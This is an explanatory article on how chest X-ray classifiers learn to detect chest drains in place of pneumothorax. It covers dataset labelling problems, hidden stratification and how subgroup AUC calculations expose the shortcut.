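# Chest drains and other shortcuts in chest X-ray classifiers

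## What are a pneumothorax, a chest drain and a chest X-ray classifier?

A chest X-ray classifier is a computer model that scores how likely a chest X-ray is to show a finding, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Large public collections of hospital images, which began to appear in 2017, let many research groups train such models, and some groups have claimed expert-level accuracy. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall. The tube is clearly visible on every X-ray until it is removed, so a classifier can achieve high accuracy by detecting the tube and relying little on the lung itself. Such a classifier recognises patients who have already been diagnosed but tends to miss those who still need a diagnosis.

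### Air around the lung

A thin membrane called the pleura covers each lung, and a second layer of it lines the inside of the chest wall. Normally the two layers lie against each other. If air gets between them, for example through a burst blister on the lung or a wound from a broken rib, the lung comes away from the wall and partly or wholly collapses. This is called a pneumothorax. It can cause sudden chest pain and breathlessness, though a small one may cause no symptoms.

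When the patient is standing, the air rises to the top of the chest, and the X-ray shows the edge of the lung below it as a fine white line, roughly parallel to the chest wall. The area outside the line is evenly dark. The branching blood vessels that give a normal lung its faint pattern, called lung markings, stop at the line. The line and the absence of markings beyond it are both easy to miss, and a fold of skin or the border of the shoulder blade can look like the line.

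A pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is X-rayed lying down. The air rises to the highest point, which is now the front of the chest, so it sits in front of the lung instead of beside it and there may be no edge to see. Patients X-rayed lying down are mostly too ill to stand, and they are also the most likely to have drains. For both of these reasons, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, used only X-rays of this kind, from a Munich hospital.

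The danger of a pneumothorax depends on its size, the patient's underlying lung health, and whether air is still leaking in. In a tension pneumothorax, which is an emergency, air enters the space around the lung with each breath and cannot leave. The pressure pushes the heart aside and hinders the return of blood to it, and the patient can die within minutes. Staff who suspect a tension pneumothorax release the air immediately, without waiting for an X-ray.

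For the rest, Rueckel and colleagues list observation, a drain or surgery as the options. Doctors may just watch a small pneumothorax in a patient who feels well, and repeat the X-ray to check that it shrinks. They usually treat a larger one, or one that leaves the patient short of breath, with a drain, though some first try to draw the air out with a needle. The drain is a flexible tube that runs between two ribs to a one-way valve or a water seal, so that air can get out but not back in. Surgeons operate when the leak does not close or the lung keeps collapsing. The wall of the drain contains a strip that blocks X-rays, so that staff can check the drain's position. On the X-ray, the strip appears as a long bright stripe that is far easier to see than the edge of a lung.

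### One patient, seven films

For example, a man might come to an emergency department with chest pain. His first film shows a pneumothorax and no drain. A doctor puts in a drain and orders a second film to check where its tip lies. The drain stays in for four days, with a film each morning. By the third morning the lung may look fully expanded again, but the drain remains until the air leak has clearly stopped. After removing it, the doctor orders a seventh film to check that the lung has stayed expanded.

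Five of the seven films show a drain. Only the first of the other two could have given the staff new information. If the radiologist writes "small residual pneumothorax" on the first two or three mornings, the hospital's archive gains several positive films with a drain from this patient and only one without.

Real stays can be much longer. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, counted the films per patient in NIH-CXR14, the best-known public collection. The 7% of patients with more than ten studies supplied 45% of the images, and 151 people had more than fifty each. She attributes many of these series to daily films in intensive care, which change very little from day to day.

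Some films that show a pneumothorax but no drain come from patients who have already been diagnosed. The man's seventh film has no drain, but it is still a positive if a little air remains. The same is true of each follow-up film of a patient whose doctors have decided to watch and wait. In the Munich images, 170 of the 677 one-sided pneumothoraces had no drain. Of those 170, 69 measured less than a centimetre across, a size that doctors often leave alone, but 55 measured more than two centimetres. The published annotations do not separate new cases from known ones, so "no drain" is only a rough proxy for "untreated".

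A drain doesn't prove that a patient has a pneumothorax, either. Of the 2,302 Munich films without a pneumothorax, 293 (12.7%) showed a drain. Doctors also use drains to remove fluid or blood, and a drain may stay in after the air is gone. Rueckel and colleagues chose their films so that about 25% showed a pneumothorax, so none of these percentages reflects the rate on a hospital ward.

### Where the images and labels come from

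Training a classifier takes tens of thousands of labelled images, and paying radiologists to label them is expensive. But hospitals already have a written report for nearly every X-ray, and most public datasets use labels that software extracted from those reports.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, did this for the NIH Clinical Center. Two programs searched the reports for names of diseases, and hand-written grammatical rules then removed mentions that were negated or doubtful, so "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" counts as three absences. Their first release had eight labels, and a version with fourteen, NIH-CXR14, followed the same year. To check the method, they ran it on reports from another collection that people had already coded, but they did not compare the labels with the images. For pneumothorax, 90% of its positive labels were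 right and it found 82% of the cases. The collection held only 22 reports of pneumothorax, so the 90% is something like 18 out of 20.

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote a more careful program for CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital described in *CheXpert* (2019). It searches the summary section of each report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per finding. It labels "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain, whereas a cruder rule would record an absence because of the word "exclude". MIMIC-CXR, an even larger collection from a Boston hospital, has labels from two report-reading programs, according to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019).

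PadChest comes from Alicante in Spain. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, had physicians label 27% of the reports and trained a neural network on those labels to label the rest. The fifth dataset, SIIM-ACR, is a subset of NIH-CXR14 that radiologists prepared for a 2019 competition by outlining the air in each pneumothorax. The overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports 12,047 images, with 3,205 held back for testing. *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation* used 2,391 of the images showing a pneumothorax, with their outlines.

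| Dataset | Images | Patients | Films from | Label for drains at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1992–2015 | no |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 65,240 | 2002–2017 | no, only "Support Devices" |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | (227,827 studies) | 2011–2016 | no |
| PadChest | 160,868 | 67,625 | 2009–2017 | yes |
| SIIM-ACR | 12,047 | part of NIH-CXR14 | as NIH-CXR14 | no |

Of the datasets in the table, only PadChest has a specific label for drains. It is on 607 studies, more than the 411 labelled for pneumothorax. But Bustos and colleagues warn that radiologists do not mention devices systematically, so a PadChest study without the label may well show a drain. CheXpert's "Support Devices" label, which is positive for 56% of the training studies, groups drains with pacemakers, feeding tubes and other devices. Anyone who wanted to compare films with and without drains in NIH-CXR14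 or CheXpert had to add the drain labels afterwards.

### How accurate the labels are

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked the NIH-CXR14 labels against 50 randomly chosen images from each class. For each image, she asked only whether the labelled finding was visible. She used two rules, a lenient one that accepted anything that could plausibly be the finding and one closer to clinical practice. Even under the lenient rule, the share of positive labels that were correct was 10 to 30 percentage points below the published figure for most classes. Emphysema, a lung disease, had the lowest share, at 14%. Most of the images labelled emphysema instead showed subcutaneous emphysema, a different condition in which air is trapped under the skin.

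Under either rule, 90% of the positive pneumothorax labels counted as correct. But 80% of the positive films showed a drain, and on these the lung often no longer looked collapsed. The 90% therefore seems to include many films on which the drain was the only visible trace of the disease. Among the positive films without a drain, 60% of the labels were correct.

That last figure is shaky. If it comes from the same 50 images, it rests on about ten, which one person read from files with far fewer shades of grey than the originals. Some of the labels she judged wrong may be right, because the reporting radiologist could see more than she could. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) also gives figures of 90% and 60%, but its 90% applies to films with drains, not to the whole class. In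 both accounts, the labels are less accurate for films without drains. *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* gives some independent evidence that the pneumothorax label is unreliable. Two emergency physicians picked out 1,000 images that really showed a pneumothorax from among the 5,302 with that label in NIH-CXR14, because the label covered films both with and without one.

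Better text software would not fix this, because radiologists write for colleagues who know the patient and leave out what those colleagues already know. Oakden-Rayner gives the example of a report that consists only of "no change compared to previous". Bustos and colleagues found the same habit in Alicante, where 10,140 studies have the label "Unchanged". They advise users to replace that label with the finding from the patient's earlier film or drop it.

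Chest X-ray datasets also contain cruder faults. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) came across a blank grey image in NIH-CXR14 and, in PadChest, a skull X-ray whose labels included lung diseases.

### Training and testing a classifier

Most of the classifiers in question are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. The network turns an image into a score $p$ between 0 and 1 for each finding, and the training program compares the score with the label $y$, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The usual penalty is

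$$L = -[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

The penalty for a positive image is about 0.1 if its score is 0.9, and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this with new batches of images many thousands of times. The label is a single digit for the whole image, so it doesn't indicate where the finding is.

A network can memorise its training images, so developers test it on images it was not trained on. They normally keep back a validation set, to choose between versions of the model, and a test set, to measure the final version. All of a patient's films have to go into the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of training films. For CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues avoided testing against mined labels by having three radiologists label a validation set of 200 studies and five label a test set of 500. Pneumothorax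 was not among the five findings on which they compared their model with radiologists. NIH-CXR14 came with no radiologist-labelled set. A model that reproduces the errors in its training labels will look good on test images whose labels contain the same errors, a risk that Oakden-Rayner calls failing silently.

An invented example illustrates the standard measures. Of 1,000 test films, 100 show a pneumothorax, and a classifier flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Its *sensitivity*, the share of positives that it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged, is 90%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged films that are truly positive, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Positive predictive value falls when the disease is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 films were positive, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8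 of them and 99 of the negatives, and its positive predictive value would be about 7%.

All three also depend on the cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

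A *spurious correlate* is a feature that is correlated with a label in a dataset but isn't part of what the label means, such as a chest drain in X-rays labelled with pneumothorax. It becomes a *shortcut* when a model relies on it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) mentions a dermatology case in which ink marks on the skin around a mole were enough to flip a network's output.

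Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave the name *hidden stratification* to unlabelled subgroups within one class on which a model may perform very differently. One of their examples is a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98% of all fractures but 90% of the subtle ones, a gap that became visible only after a radiologist labelled the subtle fractures separately. The pneumothorax class of NIH-CXR14 similarly contains films with a drain and films without, and classifiers do much better on those with a drain. A missed pneumothorax is far more likely to harm a patient who has no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call untreated pneumothoraces life-threatening and treated ones usually benign, though "life-threatening" is too strong for the small untreated ones that doctors only monitor.

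## How does a network come to read the drain instead of the lung?

A network can lower its training penalty by using any feature that correlates with the positive labels, whether or not that feature has anything to do with air around the lung. The radiologist who wrote "pneumothorax" meant the air, but the training data doesn't record that. A network can lower its penalty on most positive films by responding to the drain.

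### Several rules fit the same labels

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of this problem, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its demonstration, a simple network was trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to use position rather than shape.

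At least three rules fit the training pictures: they can be sorted by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller and have fewer. Nothing in the pictures favours shape, though most people would use it. Finding out which rule a network has learned requires testing it on pictures for which the rules give different answers. For pneumothorax, those are X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no drain, or a drain but no pneumothorax.

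The idea is older than the 2020 paper. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work on "dataset bias" and describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had described the chest drain a year before the paper. Geirhos and colleagues' contribution was to treat many such failures as one problem and to list what determines the rule a network learns: its architecture, its training data, the penalty, and the procedure that adjusts its numbers.

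They argue that the usual penalty and the usual adjustment procedure both favour simple features. Once a simple feature predicts the label, the penalty does little to make the network learn more, and the adjustment procedure tends to find simple rules first. More data doesn't necessarily help, since a larger archive can contain the same correlation. A different architecture sometimes helps. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, would not have learned the positions of the stars and moons. But those filters are well suited to finding a drain, because it looks much the same wherever it lies.

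### What a drain is worth in odds

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, drew a balanced subset from SIIM-ACR and counted the films with drains:

| | Drain visible | No drain visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 1,753 | 626 | 2,379 |
| Negatives | 266 | 2,113 | 2,379 |

The counts are theirs, but the arithmetic that follows is this reference's own. The two classes are the same size, so before anyone looks at a film, the odds that it is positive are 1 to 1. The drain changes them as follows:

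$$\text{drain visible: } \frac{1753}{266} \approx 6.6 \qquad\qquad \text{no drain visible: } \frac{626}{2113} \approx 0.30$$

A visible drain therefore multiplies the odds by about 6.6, which gives a probability of 87%. The absence of a drain multiplies them by about 0.30, which gives 23%.

Imagine the simplest network that could use this. It has one detector, $d$, which is 1 if a drain is visible and 0 if not, and two adjustable numbers, a baseline $b$ and a weight $w$:

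$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + w\,d$$

At the start, $b$ and $w$ are both zero and every film scores 0.5, so each positive with a drain pushes $w$ up by the same amount as each negative with a drain pushes it down. There are 1,753 positives with drains and 266 negatives with drains, so $w$ rises. The average score then becomes too high, and the baseline $b$ falls to compensate. The penalty is lowest at $b \approx -1.2$ and $w \approx 3.1$. By then the average penalty has fallen by nearly a third, from 0.69 to 0.47, although the network has no information about the lung.

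The falling baseline harms untreated patients. A film without a drain keeps the lowered baseline, so evidence from the lung has to offset the drop. This happens even though the network has no detector for missing drains.

A real network also uses some evidence from the lung. If that evidence and the drain are independent within each class, which is a simplification, their effects on the odds multiply. The man with chest pain from the previous section might have a lung edge whose appearance is three times as common in positives as in negatives. On his first film, the odds are then 0.30 × 3, or about 0.9. This is a probability of 47%, so the network misses the pneumothorax at a cut-off of 0.5. On his second film, the lung looks the same but a drain is in place, and the odds are 6.6 × 3, or about 20. The probability is now 95%, so the network flags the pneumothorax only after the doctor has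 treated it.

Half of the films in this subset are positive, far more than in a hospital. A lower share of positive films would change the starting odds but not the two multipliers, as long as the mix of films within each class stayed the same.

The multipliers depend on the collection and on who or what labelled the drains. The Munich counts in the previous section give 5.9 and 0.29, very close to SIIM-ACR, but the counts that Pedersen and colleagues report for the official test set of NIH-CXR14 give only 1.4 and 0.67. A network labelled the drains on the negative films in that test set. It found a drain on 46% of them, compared with 11% of the negatives in SIIM-ACR, which comes from the same archive. The network had trained only on positive films, so its labels may be far off. But the three errors that Pedersen and colleagues illustrate are all missed drains, and correcting such errors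 on negatives would further weaken the link between drains and pneumothorax.

Kina and Petersen (2026) derive the same mechanism from theory in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the films it scores 0.8 are positive. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model separately within each group it can recognise, such as films with a drain and films without. If 87% of the films with a drain and 23% of those without are positive, a model calibrated within each group will have average scores of 0.87 and 0.23. These scores are right for the archive, but for patients in whom drains and disease are less closely linked, they are too high with a drain and too low without one.

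Kina and Petersen also trained a network on CheXpert films, chosen so that 75% of the positives had a drain and 75% of the negatives did not. Its AUC was 0.995 on positives with a drain and negatives without one. When only the negatives had drains, the AUC fell to 0.226, meaning that the negative film scored higher in roughly three pairs out of four. The test set had only 100 films, and the drain labels came from another network. Even so, an AUC that far below 0.5 is hard to explain unless the drain affected the score more than the lung did.

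### Disease first, drain last

A doctor inserts a drain after recognising that air has collected around the lung, and later films show the drain. So in a patient with a pneumothorax, a drain is usually evidence that somebody has already found the condition.

Doctors diagnose diseases from their consequences. For example, a tension pneumothorax pushes the heart to one side, and this shift is a good sign of the disease because it appears whether or not anyone has noticed the pneumothorax. A drain is also a consequence, but it can't help doctors make the diagnosis because they insert it only afterward.

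Untreated patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain have no drain, whether or not they have a pneumothorax. The absence of a drain is therefore uninformative, and the correct multiplier for their odds of pneumothorax is 1. A network that learned from the SIIM-ACR subset would still apply 0.30, cutting the odds to less than a third of what they should be.

Treatment also weakens the evidence the network should learn from, because the lung re-expands while the film may still be labelled positive. Li and colleagues' counts fit this, though the difference is small. A drain is visible on 77% of the films showing the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces and on 71% of those showing the largest quarter.

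### Why the drain is easier to learn

In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), Murali, Puli and colleagues argue that a spurious feature correlated with the label does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the real one. They tested this with "dominoes", images made by placing one small picture above another. The network was supposed to learn to classify the lower picture, a coat or a dress. The upper picture was spurious, but in training it also matched the label perfectly.

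When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to recognise than clothing, the network got almost every similar domino right. Its accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing, when the upper half was blanked out. When the upper picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than clothing, accuracy stayed at 99% with the upper half blank. Murali and colleagues ranked the pictures by difficulty by counting the layers a network needed before its answer settled.

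The main reason to think a drain is easier to learn than the edge of a lung is how the two look. Li and colleagues contrast the "highly conspicuous" drain with the subtle pleural line at the lung's edge.

Shrinking the image probably makes the difference larger. Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A chest X-ray covers roughly 35 to 43 centimetres, so each pixel spans more than 1.5 millimetres. The pleural line is usually thinner than that and can blend into its surroundings, while a drain, at several millimetres across, is still a few pixels wide. Li and colleagues suspect that one of their models lost important detail at this input size, but they did not test this by changing the image size. They have some indirect evidence from a model called Ark+, which they used to outline the air in each pneumothorax. The overlap with the reference outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38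 using features from coarse patches of the image and 0.43 using features from fine ones.

Positives without a drain are also a minority, 26% of the positives in the SIIM-ACR subset and about 20% in the NIH-CXR14 test set. Once the simple network above has learned the drain, it gives positives with a drain a score of 0.87. Their error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.13, so they now contribute little to what the network learns about the lung. Positives without a drain have an error of 0.77, and although there are only 626 of them, they supply about two thirds of the remaining upward push from the positives. What the network goes on to learn about collapsed lungs therefore depends heavily on these films, so their number matters.

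In NIH-CXR14, many of the positives without a visible drain may also be mislabelled. If Oakden-Rayner's uncertain figure of 60% correct labels holds, only about 12 of every 100 positives show a pneumothorax with no visible drain for a network to learn from. The problem should be smaller in SIIM-ACR, where people outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues predicted that a classifier would do better on films with drains because such films are more common, the drain is easy to see, and the labels are better. The classifier did, but that result can't show which of these reasons mattered, because they all occur together in a real archive.

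### Experiments with artificial shortcuts

Researchers can use artificial cues to vary one thing at a time. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added one of three cues to 2,914 CheXpert films, half with a pneumothorax and half with no finding. The first cue was faint random noise over the whole image, like the traces a particular scanner might leave. The second was a small square in a fixed place, and the third was the same square in a place that changed from film to film. The squares represented local objects such as hospital tags and treatment devices.

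They varied how closely the cue matched the label in training, from 75% to 100%. In the test set, the cue was equally common in both classes, so it could not help predict the label. They measured sensitivity at a cut-off of 0.5, separately for positives where the cue fitted the training pattern and positives where it did not. The table gives the difference between the two sensitivities for a network with ordinary training. A difference of 1 means that the network found all of one group and none of the other.

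| Link between cue and label in training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue in training | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A network relies more on a cue when the cue is more strongly linked to the label. Reliance also depends on how easy the cue is to find. At 75%, the gap is almost twice as large for the fixed square as for the moving one. Boland and colleagues connect this with a finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks rely more on features that are easy to extract, even when harder ones predict the label better. Labeling errors can't easily explain the gaps, since the cues were added by computer and were unrelated to how well a radiologist had described the film.

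The gradual rise also weakens a claim by Geirhos and colleagues that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", because the network used both the square and the lung when the square was less closely linked to the label. In the SIIM-ACR subset, the presence or absence of a real drain matches the label on 81% of the films. That is between Boland and colleagues' two weakest settings, if their percentages measure the same kind of agreement. A drain varies in position like the moving square, so a rough guess for its gap would be between 0.20 and 0.42.

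Another of their results shows that a network can learn something about lungs and still miss patients. After training with the moving square at 100%, the network had an AUC of 0.70 on films without squares, not far below the 0.75 of a network trained without the cue, so it had evidently learned to recognise many collapsed lungs. Yet the gap of 0.99 means that, at a cut-off of 0.5, it missed practically every positive without a square. It still ranked these films fairly well, but it scored nearly all of them too low, as the sinking baseline would predict. Noise did more damage, since after training with noise at 100%, the AUC on clean films was 0.49, no better than chance.

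Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers, called probes, to the networks' intermediate layers to see where the cues took effect. They trained each probe to predict pneumothorax from its layer's output, and measured confidence as the distance of the probe's scores from 0.5. The probes were more confident in networks trained with a perfectly linked cue than in a network trained on clean films. This overconfidence was already extreme in the earliest layers when the cue was noise, but became large only in later layers when the cue was either square. Their explanation is that early layers respond to fine texture, which is enough to detect noise, whereas recognising a shape in one part of the image takes several layers.

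A drain should behave more like a square than like noise, but a square is much simpler and, unlike a drain, doesn't re-expand the lung. All the networks in these experiments were convolutional, so the pattern across layers may differ in the transformer models that many groups now use. Pedersen and colleagues did see confidence rise late for real drains in MedCLIP, a model trained on images and reports, but it also rose for positives without a drain.

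## Why does a high overall score fail to show it?

Most positives in the public archives show a drain, so a classifier that relies on the drain gets most positives right. The extreme case is a drain-only rule, a hypothetical classifier that reports a pneumothorax exactly when a drain is visible. Its scores are easy to calculate and provide a useful baseline for real models.

### The score of a rule that ignores the lung

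In the balanced SIIM-ACR subset that Li and colleagues drew, 1,753 of the 2,379 positives and 266 of the 2,379 negatives show a drain. The drain-only rule therefore has a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 88.8%. It classifies 3,866 of the 4,758 films correctly (81.3%). Its AUC is 0.81, counting a tie between a positive and a negative as half.

On the 2,739 films without a drain, however, the rule flags nothing, so its sensitivity is 0. It gives them all the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Its accuracy is still 77%, because most of these films are negative.

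Suppose 20 of 1,000 films from an emergency department show a new pneumothorax, and no patient has a drain yet. The rule misses all 20, but its accuracy rises to 98%.

The rule's 1,753 correct reports on the SIIM-ACR films don't help with diagnosis, because a doctor had already treated each of those patients with a drain. A test compares the report with the label, and the label doesn't record whether a doctor had already made the diagnosis.

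### Overall AUC as an average

A real classifier also uses some evidence from the lung, and its overall AUC can hide a weakness in the same way. Suppose a test set has $n_D$ positives with a drain, $n_O$ positives without one, and $N$ negatives. Let $W_D$ and $W_O$ be the numbers of pairs in which a positive from each group scores higher than a negative. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{W_D + W_O}{(n_D+n_O)\,N} = \frac{n_D}{n_D+n_O}\cdot\frac{W_D}{n_D N} + \frac{n_O}{n_D+n_O}\cdot\frac{W_O}{n_O N}$$

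The fractions $W_D/(n_D N)$ and $W_O/(n_O N)$ are the AUCs of the two groups. If $\pi$ is the share of positives with a drain, this becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \pi\,\text{AUC}_D + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}_O$$

The identity is exact for any classifier, as long as both groups of positives face the same negatives.

If 80% of the positives have a drain, a classifier could rank all of those above every negative, guess on the rest, and still have an AUC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The overall AUC also changes with the share of positives that have a drain, even if the classifier stays the same. If the AUC is 0.94 for positives with a drain and 0.77 for those without, the overall AUC is 0.94 when every positive has a drain, 0.855 when half do, and 0.77 when none do.

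An experiment by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues can be used to check the identity. They tested classifiers on three sets, each with 300 negatives without drains and 300 positives. All of the positives had a drain in one set, none in another and half in the third. If the identity holds, the AUC for the mixed set should lie midway between the other two. It was within 0.011 of the midpoint in all eight comparisons, which covered four sizes of training set and test films from two archives. For the largest training set and films from CheXpert, the midpoint is 0.807 and the measured AUC was 0.810. The small differences are probably due to sampling, since the mixed set had only 150 positives of each kind instead of 300.

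### Four kinds of pair

Some negatives have drains too, so there are four kinds of pair to consider. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove the general version of the identity, for any number of groups:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\text{AUC}_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{|P_i|\,|N_j|}{|P|\,|N|}$$

$P_i$ is the set of positives in group $i$, $N_j$ is the set of negatives in group $j$, and $\text{AUC}_{ij}$ compares only those two sets. Each weight is the share of all positive-negative pairs that come from $P_i$ and $N_j$. Sudjianto and Liu have credit and fraud models in mind. Their smallest example has six cases in two groups. The overall AUC is 0.89, although the model does no better than chance within one group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on how uneven testing of patients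 distorts medical labels, already contains the formula for two groups, though Sudjianto and Liu believe their decomposition is the first of its kind.

The table applies the formula to the SIIM-ACR counts for the drain-only rule and for a hypothetical "mixed" classifier that also uses the lung. The mixed classifier would have an AUC of 0.80 from the lung alone. It then multiplies the odds by 6.6 if it detects a drain and by 0.30 if it doesn't, using the multipliers calculated earlier from the same counts. The calculation assumes that the lung evidence follows bell curves of equal width in positives and negatives, and that it is independent of the drain within each class.

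| Positive | Negative | Share of pairs | AUC, drain-only rule | AUC, mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drain | no drain | 65.4% | 1 | 0.996 |
| drain | drain | 8.2% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| no drain | no drain | 23.4% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| no drain | drain | 2.9% | 0 | 0.16 |
| all | all | 100% | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Using the drain raises the mixed classifier's overall AUC from 0.80 to 0.91, although the classifier is no better at detecting pneumothorax from the lung itself. At a cut-off of 0.5, its sensitivity is 81% and specificity 86%. But it flags 99% of the positives with a drain and only 33% of those without one, so it would find about seven of the 20 new pneumothoraces in the emergency department.

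Its AUC on those emergency films would still be 0.80, because none of them has a drain and the missing drain lowers every score equally. A lower cut-off would catch many of the missed cases but cause more false alarms, and it helps only if someone knows that the scores are too low. It also can't make up for anything the network failed to learn about the lung because the drain was easier to learn.

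The hardest pairing is a positive without a drain against a negative with one, because the drain raises the score of the wrong film. These pairs make up only 2.9% of the total, so a classifier that got every one of them in the wrong order would lose only 0.029 of overall AUC. They matter more in practice if a hospital's software sorts the films waiting for a radiologist by score, because a patient with an untreated pneumothorax could then wait behind one whose lung has already re-expanded.

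Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, address a similar problem in software that detects abusive online comments. Such software can learn to treat the name of a frequently attacked group, such as "muslim", as a sign of abuse. The paper proposes separate AUCs for comparisons across groups, so that other results cannot hide errors involving a small group. A classifier is likely to miss positives in a group if they score below negatives from outside it, and to raise false alarms if the group's negatives score above positives from outside it.

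The hardest pair of chest films is one with a pneumothorax but no drain and one with a drain but no pneumothorax. This pair can produce both a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm. Suppose the first film scores 0.3 and the second scores 0.6. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier makes both errors. At 0.7 it only misses the pneumothorax, and at 0.2 it only raises the false alarm.

Comparing a classifier's AUC on films with drains to its AUC on films without them can fail to reveal the shortcut. All the films in each group have the same drain status, so the drain can't help to rank them. The drain-only rule has an AUC of 0.5 in both groups and the mixed classifier has 0.80 in both, so there is no gap for either.

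This may affect Pedersen and colleagues' result for MedCLIP on the official NIH-CXR14 test set. The AUC was 0.840 for films with drains, 0.812 for films without and 0.839 overall. If both groups of positives had been compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC would be 0.830, given the number of positives in each group, so each group was probably compared with its own negatives. In that case, the pairs that mix films with and without drains must have an average AUC of about 0.85. That average could combine a very high AUC for the easy pairs with a poor one for the hard pairs. The gap of 0.028 between films with and without drains is therefore weak evidence that the model makes little use of the drain.

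### A mismatch in the best-known figures

The most widely cited figures come from a test on NIH-CXR14 by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. They report an AUC of 0.94 for positives with a drain, 0.77 for positives without one and 0.87 overall, and they put the share of positives with a drain at 80%. These numbers don't fit together. The identity gives

$$0.80 \times 0.94 + 0.20 \times 0.77 = 0.906$$

Rounding can't account for the difference, because even the lowest values that round to 0.94 and 0.77 would give 0.90.

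Pedersen and colleagues count drains on 1,692 of the 2,665 positives in the official test set, or 63.5%. With that share, the identity gives 0.878. Rounding could explain the difference from 0.87, but the count comes from non-expert annotators and may not cover the same films.

The mismatch has several possible explanations, and the published details do not settle which is right. The 80% may describe a different set of images from the AUCs, since Oakden-Rayner gives the same percentage in her separate review of the dataset's labels. The radiologist and the non-experts may have disagreed about what counts as a drain. The two groups of positives may have been compared with different negatives, in which case the simple identity doesn't apply. Or the overall AUC may come from a different set of images or another run of the model.

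If 80% of the positives had a drain, the AUC was 0.94 for those positives and 0.87 overall, and every AUC used the same negatives, then the AUC for positives without a drain would have to be about 0.59 instead of 0.77, which would make the classifier look worse.

### Held-out films and other hospitals

A network that has learned to rely on the drain can still score well on a random held-out test set, because a random split puts drains into the training and test sets in about the same proportions. Keeping all of a patient's films in one set doesn't break the link between drain and label. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleadingly high average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that results on a held-out set "may be falsely reassuring" when nobody has labelled the subgroups.

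Films from another hospital are a better test for some shortcuts, such as noise from a particular scanner or a marker that only one department uses. But hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. On the Munich counts given earlier, the drain-only rule has a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 87% and an AUC of 0.81, the same AUC as on the American films in SIIM-ACR. Someone who saw only the two AUCs might conclude that the rule generalises well.

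An outside test can reveal that a classifier relies on drains only if the link between drains and the label is weaker in the test data than in the training data. By Pedersen and colleagues' counts, the link is weaker in the official NIH-CXR14 test set, where the drain-only rule has an AUC of 0.59. But that figure depends on the doubtful machine-made drain labels described earlier.

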